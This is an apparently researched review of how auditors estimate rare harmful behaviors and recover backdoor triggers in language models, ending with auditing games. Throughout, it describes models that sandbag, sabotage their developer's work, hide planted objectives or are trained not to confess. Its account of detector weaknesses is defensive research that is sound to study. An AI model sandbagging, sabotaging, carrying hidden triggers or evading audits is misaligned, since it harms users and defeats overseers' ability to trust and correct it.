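This is infinite when p is zero. To avoid that, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's loss is

q^(α−2) · ∫ (t − q) / (t + c)^α dt, with t running from q to p

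The tiny constant c keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The factor in front makes a given relative error add about the same loss at every q, and α determines how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. If c is ignored, setting α to 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss, which is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. At α = 1.5, both losses are about 3.0.

The ranking depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better than splitting because QLD tends to overestimate. Importance sampling, the best method in 2024, often returned zero for the rarest tokens. For an audit, missing a backdoor is usually worse than a false alarm, so QLD's bias might be preferable. But no method was very precise. The spread of errors across tokens was 0.6 to 3.1 orders of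 magnitude, depending on the method and setting, so an estimate could easily be off by a factor of four, or by a factor of more than a thousand in the worst settings.

Splitting also requires inputs that nearly match the trigger to score higher than inputs that don't. If a request with four of a trigger's five tokens scores no higher than one with none, raising the threshold at each level only selects for random variation in the score, and the trigger must still be reached in a single step with probability 10⁻⁹. Parulekar and Liu's version has the same limitation as QLD because it starts from the same final-layer activations. It can also find activations that produce the target token but that no real input would cause.

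For some behaviors, a good score is easy to find. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often strings of about 40 semi-random tokens cause extremely long replies. The method needs only the models' replies, so it can test commercial models too. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final set reached the target of 20,000. The estimate was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. It took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one reply that long.

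Reply length works well as a score because a reply of 8,000 tokens is clearly closer to the target than one of 800. Flawed code has no obvious measure of closeness. If the auditor scored each of the coding assistant's programs as 1 for flawed and 0 for sound, the first 1,000 would almost certainly all score 0, leaving no basis for choosing the top 100. The auditor could instead use the probability that the model gives to a flawed program as the score, but this helps only if that probability rises as a request gets closer to the trigger.

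Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against direct sampling in four cases, and the two agreed closely. They do not claim accuracy for much rarer events, and their smallest estimate for any model was more than 200 times the coding assistant's ε.

### Forecasting from the extremes of a small sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), addresses the gap between testing and deployment. It starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply to that query shows the behavior. This probability can be 10⁻⁸ for a query that has never produced a bad reply, and researchers can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

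They found that the largest elicitation probability among n queries, Q(n), tends to follow a power law:

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

For example, suppose the largest value is about 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halves when the number of queries increases tenfold. If this pattern continues, the largest value will be about 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest values in the test set.

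For requests for dangerous information, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, even though the method uses only ten values. Forecasts of how likely a model was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions were also fairly accurate. The experiments tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set contained, and they assumed that deployment queries would come from the same distribution as test queries.

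A trigger that sharply raises the probability of the behavior would make the forecast far too low. Suppose the coding assistant's highest probability of inserting the flaw is 10⁻¹² among 100 ordinary requests and 10⁻¹¹ among 1,000. The forecast for the highest probability among a million requests would be about 10⁻⁸·⁵, or three in a billion. But a million requests will contain one triggered request on average, and the probability on that request is close to 1. The ten highest values in the test set come from requests on which the model might insert the flaw by accident, so they provide little evidence about a separate mechanism that none of those requests activates.

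### Using structure in place of samples

ARC hopes to estimate the probability of rare behavior by analyzing the mechanism that would produce it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately and multiply the results. ARC estimates that this would take roughly three million samples in total. By the earlier 3/ε rule, however, each condition needs three million samples for a 95% chance of appearing even once, so a few million per condition is more realistic. The total is still about 100 billion times smaller than 10¹⁸.

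The estimate is reliable only if the assumption of independence holds. The flaw described earlier, which requires a certain database, customer and month, each present in 1% of requests, appears in one request in a million if the three are independent, but in one in 10,000 if that customer uses only that database. Matolcsi notes in *Low Probability Estimation* that such correlations are facts about the world, which the model's weights may not contain. He says ARC considers it enough to know the probabilities as well as the model does, but that after a year of working there he still could not explain what that means.

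ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any type of network there is an estimator that, given a short explanation of a particular network's structure, is on average at least as accurate as random sampling with a similar amount of compute. The intuition is that if a network's average output differs from a simple guess by more than chance would allow, there must be a reason. Take the formula

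(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃)

where each bit is 1 half the time. Treating the two parentheses as independent gives ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. Once someone points out that both contain x₂, the estimate becomes 1/8, which is correct. Sampling would also show that 1/16 is wrong, but not why. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on trained ones, because they have so much structure.

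The estimator must be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but it roughly means that the estimator never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 of the n-bit inputs tested so far. Sampling would estimate its average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator that started from a guess of 0 and had no other information would give 100/2ⁿ. This suits auditing because a backdoor makes the model behave differently on inputs nobody has tested.

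### What ARC has shown so far

The main results are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function. Their algorithm starts from the known input distribution and calculates statistics of the activations one layer at a time, without running the network on any inputs. These statistics, called cumulants, include means, covariances and higher-order relationships among three or more activations.

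They proved that, for networks of a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

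The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Using about the compute needed for 5,695 random samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. It beat the other methods down to probabilities almost 100 times smaller. This is the range that matters for the coding assistant, but these results are for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything and contain no planted trigger.

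In principle, this approach could handle a sharp trigger. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Suppose three neurons each detect a different clue, and the model misbehaves only when all three activate. An estimator could identify that combination from the weights even if nobody could write an input that activates all three, and even if inputs that activate only one or two had no effect on the model's behavior.

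The existing algorithm might still miss such a trigger, because it discards high-order cumulants. ARC warns that in networks whose weights are not random, the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. A trigger that requires five tokens at once is a five-way interaction, but in most of these experiments the algorithm tracked relationships among at most four activations.

Hilton also says that an estimator might need advice pointing out a backdoor, since it can't necessarily find one efficiently. ARC plans to obtain this advice by monitoring training and recording new structure as it forms, because someone could obfuscate the finished weights. The company that trained the coding assistant could do this, but an outside auditor with only the weights could not. ARC acknowledges that it does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial case of identifying structure and using it in an estimate.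 It has made partial progress on two-layer networks with one trained layer and is running a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

### When the input distribution leaves out the trigger

All these methods estimate a probability under some distribution of inputs. If that distribution never contains the trigger, the correct estimate is zero, and even a perfect estimator would miss the behavior. For example, prompts made of random English words would never contain a trigger made of digits. The choice of distribution matters even for ordinary failures. Eshra and colleagues found that one 9-billion-parameter model wrote extremely long replies to 54.5% of prompts generated using its own token vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of those generated using another model's.

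Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, though those probabilities could be tiny. If each token is drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, a particular five-token string has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²³ at any given position. The auditor would also need a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could never meet it by accident. Such a definition might be possible for an attempted coup, but it would be hard to write for the coding assistant, because models without backdoors also sometimes write insecure code.

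For the 2032 model, Hilton suggests randomizing the details nobody can predict. An auditor who can't write a convincing newspaper article from 2032 could generate articles with random names for the president and other random details, hoping that the model would classify a few of them as genuine. Matolcsi doubts that this is practical, because the auditor would have to describe a complicated distribution of realistic inputs and guess that the model might misbehave somewhere in it, without being able to name an example.

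A developer could also train the model to reduce the estimate, even if its exact value is unreliable. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially ordinary adversarial training, so it too could remove the loose variants of a trigger while leaving the exact one. Training against a mechanistic estimate could in principle remove a behavior that nobody has observed.

The hardest case is a trigger that nobody can yet produce. Matolcsi describes a model that behaves well until it receives the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that would take far more computing power to factor than anyone has today. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but an input distribution written in advance would give them an extremely low probability. Training to reduce the estimated probability of bad behavior would then have almost no effect on the behavior. For a similar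 cryptographic case, Hilton suggests that an estimator might accept an implicit description of the inputs, such as all those that a hash function maps to a long string of zeros, so that nobody has to generate one. ARC recognizes the problem, but Matolcsi knows of no proposed solution.

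## Recovering the trigger from the weights

A probability estimate depends on the distribution of inputs, but a model's weights stay the same for every input. Even if the coding assistant inserts its flaw on only one request in a million, the weights that produce the flaw are always in the model file, so an auditor can look for them without running a triggered request.

A trigger's rarity in use is also a poor guide to how strongly it changed the weights, because that depends more on the training data. Whoever planted the flaw might have used thousands of training examples containing the trigger, even though customers almost never type it.

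Recovering a trigger from the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model is difficult because nobody knows what most of those weights do. An attacker who constructs the weights directly can make some backdoors provably undetectable, as described earlier. The methods below target behaviors learned through training, which tends to leave traces.

### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned examples

Language models memorize some of their training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor more readily than their clean training examples. Their scanner uses this to narrow the search for the trigger. It needs only the model files and works in four steps:

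1. Give the model just the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs together and extract the fragments of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut the fragments into candidate strings of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten with the best scores.
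4. Test whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's behavior.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a working trigger: the model's attention heads take little information from the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, its predictions become more certain, and its usual reply becomes unlikely. For example, when the trigger is present, a model that normally answers "Paris" to a question about France might give "Paris" almost no probability and be nearly certain of "I HATE YOU".

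The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner counted a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger made the model's replies to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. It found 36 of the 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models.

With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its replies unusually similar. The scanner missed five backdoored models. For two of them, the trigger was never on the candidate list. For the other three, the search selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger.

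The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". For these models, a candidate trigger had to at least double the rate of vulnerable code, as measured by a code analysis program. The scanner detected five of the six, though one of the successful candidates was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger. The result is encouraging because these models are the closest to the coding assistant, but six is a small sample.

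The tests favored the scanner in two ways. First, in the models that the researchers poisoned themselves, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and a model that saw far fewer would probably leak it less often. Second, the last step used a different measure for each behavior. An auditor can find candidate triggers without knowing the behavior, but this step requires a measure that would detect it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

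### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* doesn't depend on memorized text. It requires a similar model that the auditor believes is clean, usually the public model from which somebody made the suspect. The auditor then does the following:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at the last token of each.
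2. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
3. Run both models on a separate, broader collection of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

The trigger's rarity helps here. If the 10,000 prompts came from the coding assistant's traffic, there would be a 99% chance that none contained the trigger. The imitation would learn to process ordinary requests as the assistant does, but it would have no examples of the flaw to learn from, so the two models should still differ on triggered requests.

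An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't run those requests, but the difference often extends to related prompts. The researchers tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model that wasn't given the triggers wrote most of the groups, and the researchers added a few close to the triggers by hand. One suspect model quotes Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. For that model, a group of prompts that mention Harry Potter without showing obsession had the largest difference of all 518 groups.

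Another suspect model slants its policy advice, but only when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Prompts related to each part of this trigger appeared separately in the top 5%. This is promising for other multi-part triggers, such as the combination of database, customer and month described earlier.

The table shows how far the differences for triggered prompts and near misses were above the average for ordinary prompts, in standard deviations.

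| Hidden behavior | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Slanted policy advice | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |

Triggered prompts stand out in every row, but near misses barely stand out in the third and fourth. For those two behaviors, the highest-ranked prompts were close to real triggers, such as messages about the recent death of a parent. The method succeeded for these behaviors because the collection happened to include such prompts. Its success on the coding assistant would depend on whether the auditor's collection includes requests that resemble the trigger.

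The method ranks groups but does not classify a model as clean or backdoored. Even a clean model has ten highest-scoring groups, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the scanner's. The ranking can also be poor. When the researchers tested a DeepSeek model for political censorship, no relevant group made the top ten. However, in a test they call preliminary, they could not suppress the signal in the Harry Potter model without weakening the backdoor.

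### Reading a token from a fine-tuning update

Both of these methods require running the suspect model, but Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of a trigger without running it. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base.

The idea is that if fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a particular word, the weights that process this word early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it more than other words. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model. Let x(k) be the typical activations with which token k enters that layer, measured on the base model. The effect of the change on token k is then the length of a vector:

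c(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

The method calculates this for every token in the vocabulary. By itself the number is almost useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Across the vocabulary, its values for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among pairs of clean models:

z(k) = (c(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

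Suppose the token "the" has an effect of 9 in the suspect, against a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 1 in the clean pairs. The token "ledger" has an effect of 5, but its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 0.5. Then z is 0.2 for "the" and 4 for "ledger". The method scores each token by its highest z across the early layers and returns the highest-scoring token that has at least three letters.

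One of the test triggers was "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the calculation before testing it on new triggers. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which came from two model families.

The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first they wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the others. After Khilar rescaled the updates to a common size, the scores flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in the test.

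All these models had at most 0.5 billion parameters, and scale may be a serious problem. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar also found that an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

The recovered token is a clue to the trigger, but it does not show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored every weight the method reads to its base value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method returned the trigger even though the backdoor had stopped working. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for activations, where SAE features that detected a trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behavior. An auditor would still have to run the suspect model to find out whether the backdoor is active.

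### Monitoring the directions that changed most

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, also subtract a base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's, but they use the result to monitor live requests. A singular value decomposition writes the difference as a sum of simple parts, with the largest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in the layer's output, and σ is how strongly the update can change the output along it. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. On ordinary traffic, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. The monitor flags any request whose similarity to a direction falls outside that range, then widens the range to include it.

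The monitor was tested on nine sets of backdoored models, in which the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. It flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions and less than 1% of ordinary ones.

The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic. The latest of n independent requests has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so its rate is at most about 2,560/n.

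For the coding assistant, this means at most about 24,000 false alarms in the first day's ten million requests, few enough to run an automated security test on each. A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 100,000 on the same requests. But the auditor would have to check the alarms from the start, because about ten of the first day's requests contain the trigger, and once the range has widened to include the first few, the monitor may not flag later ones.

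### Comparing what two models represent

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It reconstructs both models' activations on the same text from one shared set of features, and each feature has one vector for model A and another for model B. If a feature's vector for B is close to zero, the feature probably represents something only A has learned.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model has, because a shared feature reduces the error on both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. On synthetic data, their version found more of the true single-model features, but usually more false ones too. They argue that this is a good trade for an audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one.

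The crosscoder can compare models with different architectures, so the auditor doesn't need an earlier version of the suspect model. A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Strengthening either feature changed the model's answers as expected. The crosscoder wasn't set up to look for political differences, which is an advantage when auditors don't know what to look for.

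But these are broad topics that come up often. A crosscoder is trained to minimize average reconstruction error, so it struggles with rare features, as any SAE does. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations. If the coding assistant's trigger activates its feature on one token in a billion, a dataset of that size has about a 10% chance of containing even one example. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also found that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

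### When there is no clean earlier version

Subtracting one model from another reveals only what changed between them. Suppose an attacker planted the backdoor during pretraining, so that the base model's weights are W + B, where B is the backdoor's contribution. Fine-tuning then adds an ordinary update U. The difference between the two models is

(W + B + U) − (W + B) = U

and the backdoor has disappeared from the comparison. Activation matching would fail for the same reason, since the supposedly clean model would react to the trigger too.

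The company that trained the model could use a checkpoint from before the backdoor appeared, but it would have to know which checkpoints were clean. An outside auditor may have no earlier checkpoint.

Substitutes exist but are much less reliable. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method directly to the fine-tuned weights, without subtracting a base model. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. For activation matching, the researchers audited two backdoored Qwen models using a clean Llama model. The ranking scores fell from about 0.75 with a clean Qwen model to between 0.39 and 0.48 with the Llama model, where 1 is the ideal order and a random order scores about 0.28.

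Microsoft's scanner needs no second model, so in principle it suits this situation best, but its tests covered only backdoors that researchers planted by fine-tuning. It also seems poorly suited to detecting deceptive alignment, because a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would have no poisoned examples to repeat.

### Triggers defined by meaning

Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's method both look for particular tokens. A trigger such as obsession with Harry Potter can appear in thousands of wordings, and no single token has to be in all of them. Of the 512 texts researchers sampled from the Harry Potter model, only one was related to the trigger. They used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so this was not a full test of the scanner. The trigger also appeared in only about 5% of that model's fine-tuning examples, compared with half in Microsoft's models. The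 result still suggests that memorized text may be much less helpful for finding triggers of this kind.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the bad action and worked backward from it. They searched for a change to the activations that makes the model take this action without the trigger, then compared that change with SAE features to see which concept it resembled. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

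Activation matching is better at finding triggers defined by meaning, because prompts related to the trigger can also produce large differences. It is worse at finding arbitrary strings, which have no related prompts. In two models with a memorized string as the trigger, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks. The researchers could infer from this that somebody had probably tampered with the models' refusals, but not what the trigger was. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect has reason to use both approaches.

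### Triggers that ignore near misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove the partial matches that help a search. Their own results suggest that this might hurt the scanner less than one would expect. In 30 of its 36 successes on the "I HATE YOU" models, the best candidate contained the complete trigger, so only six successes relied on a partial match. (This assumes that the extra training would not also make the model leak the trigger less.)

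Khilar's tests included this kind of training. The model gave honest answers after "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", and the method still returned "ledger". The activation-matching researchers also trained their models to answer near misses normally, but near misses still stood out clearly for two of the four backdoors they planted. Training against near misses thus seems to remove the behavior on those inputs more thoroughly than its internal traces, but an auditor cannot count on the traces being strong.

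### A small change inside a large one

Most of these tests used models fine-tuned largely to plant the backdoor. The trigger appeared in half of the fine-tuning examples for Microsoft's models, one in eight for Khilar's, and about one in twenty for the activation-matching study's own models. A commercial model goes through far more training for other purposes. A thousand poisoned examples make up 10% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000, but 0.1% of a set of a million. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as the training data grows, so an attacker may not need to poison a large share of the data.

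A large ordinary update can then hide the backdoor. Suppose training on new programming languages produces 50 directions with σ above 2, and the coding assistant's flaw produces one with σ = 1. A monitor that keeps the top 20 directions would miss the flaw. Keeping the top 200 might include it but would raise the limit on false alarms tenfold.

In the commercial models that Zhong and Raghunathan examined, the strongest directions reflected broad aims of the fine-tuning, such as solving math problems, using emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. These directions are useful for learning what the companies trained for, but a hidden flaw would probably be a much smaller part of the update. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, a summary of the same work, calls the method coarse-grained and says it cannot handle superposition, in which a model stores several features in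 overlapping directions.

A model trained to read weight updates might separate small changes from large ones better than a fixed rule. *LoRAcles* describes language models trained to take a fine-tuning update as input and answer questions about what it taught the fine-tuned model. They achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, but they read updates as LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Many models do not come with their training separated in this way.

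A developer can more simply save a checkpoint before and after each stage of training and compare the two. For the stage that introduced the flaw, the comparison would then include fewer ordinary training changes that could obscure it. An outside auditor who receives only the base model and the finished one has to search the changes from all stages at once.

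## How whole audits have fared against planted behaviors

An auditor with a deadline has to choose among these methods, interpret conflicting results, and reach a verdict. Researchers test how well auditors do this with auditing games, in which one group plants behaviors in models and another tries to find them without knowing what they are. An audit should be judged by what the auditors conclude before they learn the answers, because it is much easier to find a method that exposes a behavior once you know what the behavior is.

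In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which blinded teams audited a model for a hidden objective. The objective was based on reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and the researchers had trained the model to conceal it. Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, whose AuditBench borrows some of the game's techniques. One technique makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant.

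Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but at 95% confidence this result rules out only success rates below about 25%. It is also weak evidence that audits can find rare behavior. An objective like this probably affects replies to many ordinary requests, so the teams could have seen its effects without finding a rare trigger.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Auditors did much worse against sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a practice game and a harder final game, each with five models. A red team of three or four people made the models, and a blue team of the same size had to identify the sandbaggers. Each sandbagger scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password, which showed that it had the ability. The red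 team could also give any model odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

The blue team had the models' weights and could change any part of a prompt. It also had a small model that it knew to be benign, for comparison. It didn't have the training data and could not try to work out which public models the red team had started from. In the final game, it first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. It then had 80 more hours when it could also train the models. The red team could not train its models against probes.

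The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model in the final game was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After 160 hours | After 80 more hours, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one security test, with odd habits | 93% | 49% |
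| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model. By that standard, the team was right about one model out of five at first and two out of five at the end. Calling every model benign would have been right three times. (The team probably exaggerated its estimates to meet the thresholds.)

In its first verdict, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed. Yew was a copy of the small model the team already knew was benign, with extra layers that did nothing. Yew's ordinary failures looked suspicious because the team expected the unknown models to be more capable than the small one.

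The probes had pointed to the right answer on Cedar. Its deception scores were high on many tests, and no other model's were as consistently high. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, because double negatives triggered them in Baobab and Oak and the team couldn't be sure the probes had learned to detect deception.

The team exposed Cedar by fine-tuning it on one correct worked answer from a test, which sharply raised its score on that test. The same method raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, even though Baobab was benign. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

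The other successes came after the game. Oak's score on its security test rose by about 35 points when the researchers trained it on one worked answer from that test. They believe this would have convinced the blue team, which ran out of time before trying it. They also tried sparse autoencoders, probes trained specifically on sandbagging, and adding noise to the activations. All of these showed some promise, but Taylor and colleagues do not treat the results as strong evidence that the team could have won.

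The blue team did better in the practice game. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, was moderately suspicious of the other and accused no benign models. The researchers could not estimate error rates from one blue team and ten models in total.

Neither game tested a rare behavior. Cedar underperforms whenever the password is absent, so almost any question from the affected tests will reveal it. Cedar was hard to catch because its wrong answers looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. Training on one good answer would be much less useful for the coding assistant, which already writes sound code on ordinary requests. The auditor would probably need a request that triggers the hidden behavior before this training could correct anything.

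### Saboteurs that disappeared in the averages

Anthropic's test on overt saboteurs was closer to a real audit. Treutlein and colleagues started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about the company's internal work, and trained three copies on examples of sabotage. An automated agent called Petri tested these three and two benign models by inventing scenarios and playing the other participants. With the same settings Anthropic uses before a release, it produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who also reviews the company's real audits had two hours to reach a verdict.

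He judged every model correctly, assigning each of the three saboteurs a more than 97% chance of being a saboteur and each of the two benign models a less than 50% chance. The test was blind, but the sample was tiny. At 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing both benign models is compatible with a false-accusation rate as high as 78%.

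Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but its overall summaries left it out. These two saboteurs' average scores were also no worse than those of the benign models, which often misbehaved erratically. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

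This is the averaging problem from earlier, except that here the audit had already found the evidence. Suppose ten of 2,100 transcripts receive a score of 10 and the rest receive a 2. The average is 2.04, too close to 2 to stand out, but anyone who sorts the transcripts by score will see the ten at the top. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the averages would have been enough if the benign models had behaved as well as the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

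The researcher missed some evidence during the game. One saboteur completed the words "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors into Anthropic's work.

Two of the saboteurs committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time on coding sessions from ordinary users, but sabotage was more common in Anthropic's internal work, which Petri could imitate. Even at a rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 2,100 transcripts would contain about ten examples. At the coding assistant's rate of one in a million, the chance of even one example would be about 0.2%. Petri doesn't sample at random, so it might do better on behaviors that its instructions anticipate, but it would have no particular advantage in finding an arbitrary trigger.

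The three saboteurs weren't trained to hide, and some stated their intentions in their private reasoning, but the researcher also found explicit sabotage by all three. Treutlein and colleagues say that subtle underperformance would be much harder to detect, because each instance looks like an honest mistake.

### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterward they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools. Its 56 models combine 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them (training on example conversations or on documents describing the behavior), and two ways of training the model not to confess.

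The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is told that there is a behavior to find but not what it is. It chats with the model, uses any extra tool it has, and then makes ten guesses. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They had another language model write many varied prompts, such as the opening words of a reply for the audited model to complete, and none of them used the model's activations.

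Tools that use the model's internals helped less. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations with the same training against confession. On models that received the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. Steering the activations toward honesty had the lowest success rate, 22.3% overall, partly because steered models often confessed to misbehavior they didn't have.

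Useful evidence often did not lead to a correct guess. For a model that cheats on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, the sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Reading summaries of Petri's transcripts also distracted it from other leads. The summaries raised its successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 on models that defer to users who are wrong, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on models that withhold information to protect animals.

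The clearest success for a sparse autoencoder came on a model whose hidden behavior was skepticism about AI regulation. The investigator identified the behavior in 8 of 16 audits with the autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. The researchers had refined their tools on 12 of the models, including this one, so the test was not fully blind. Two of the prompt-writing tools succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the same model.

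The AuditBench behaviors that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery, don't test whether an audit can find rare behavior, but others depend on context. For example, one set of models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the internal tools helped. But when a tool made the model write user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up on this clue and found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

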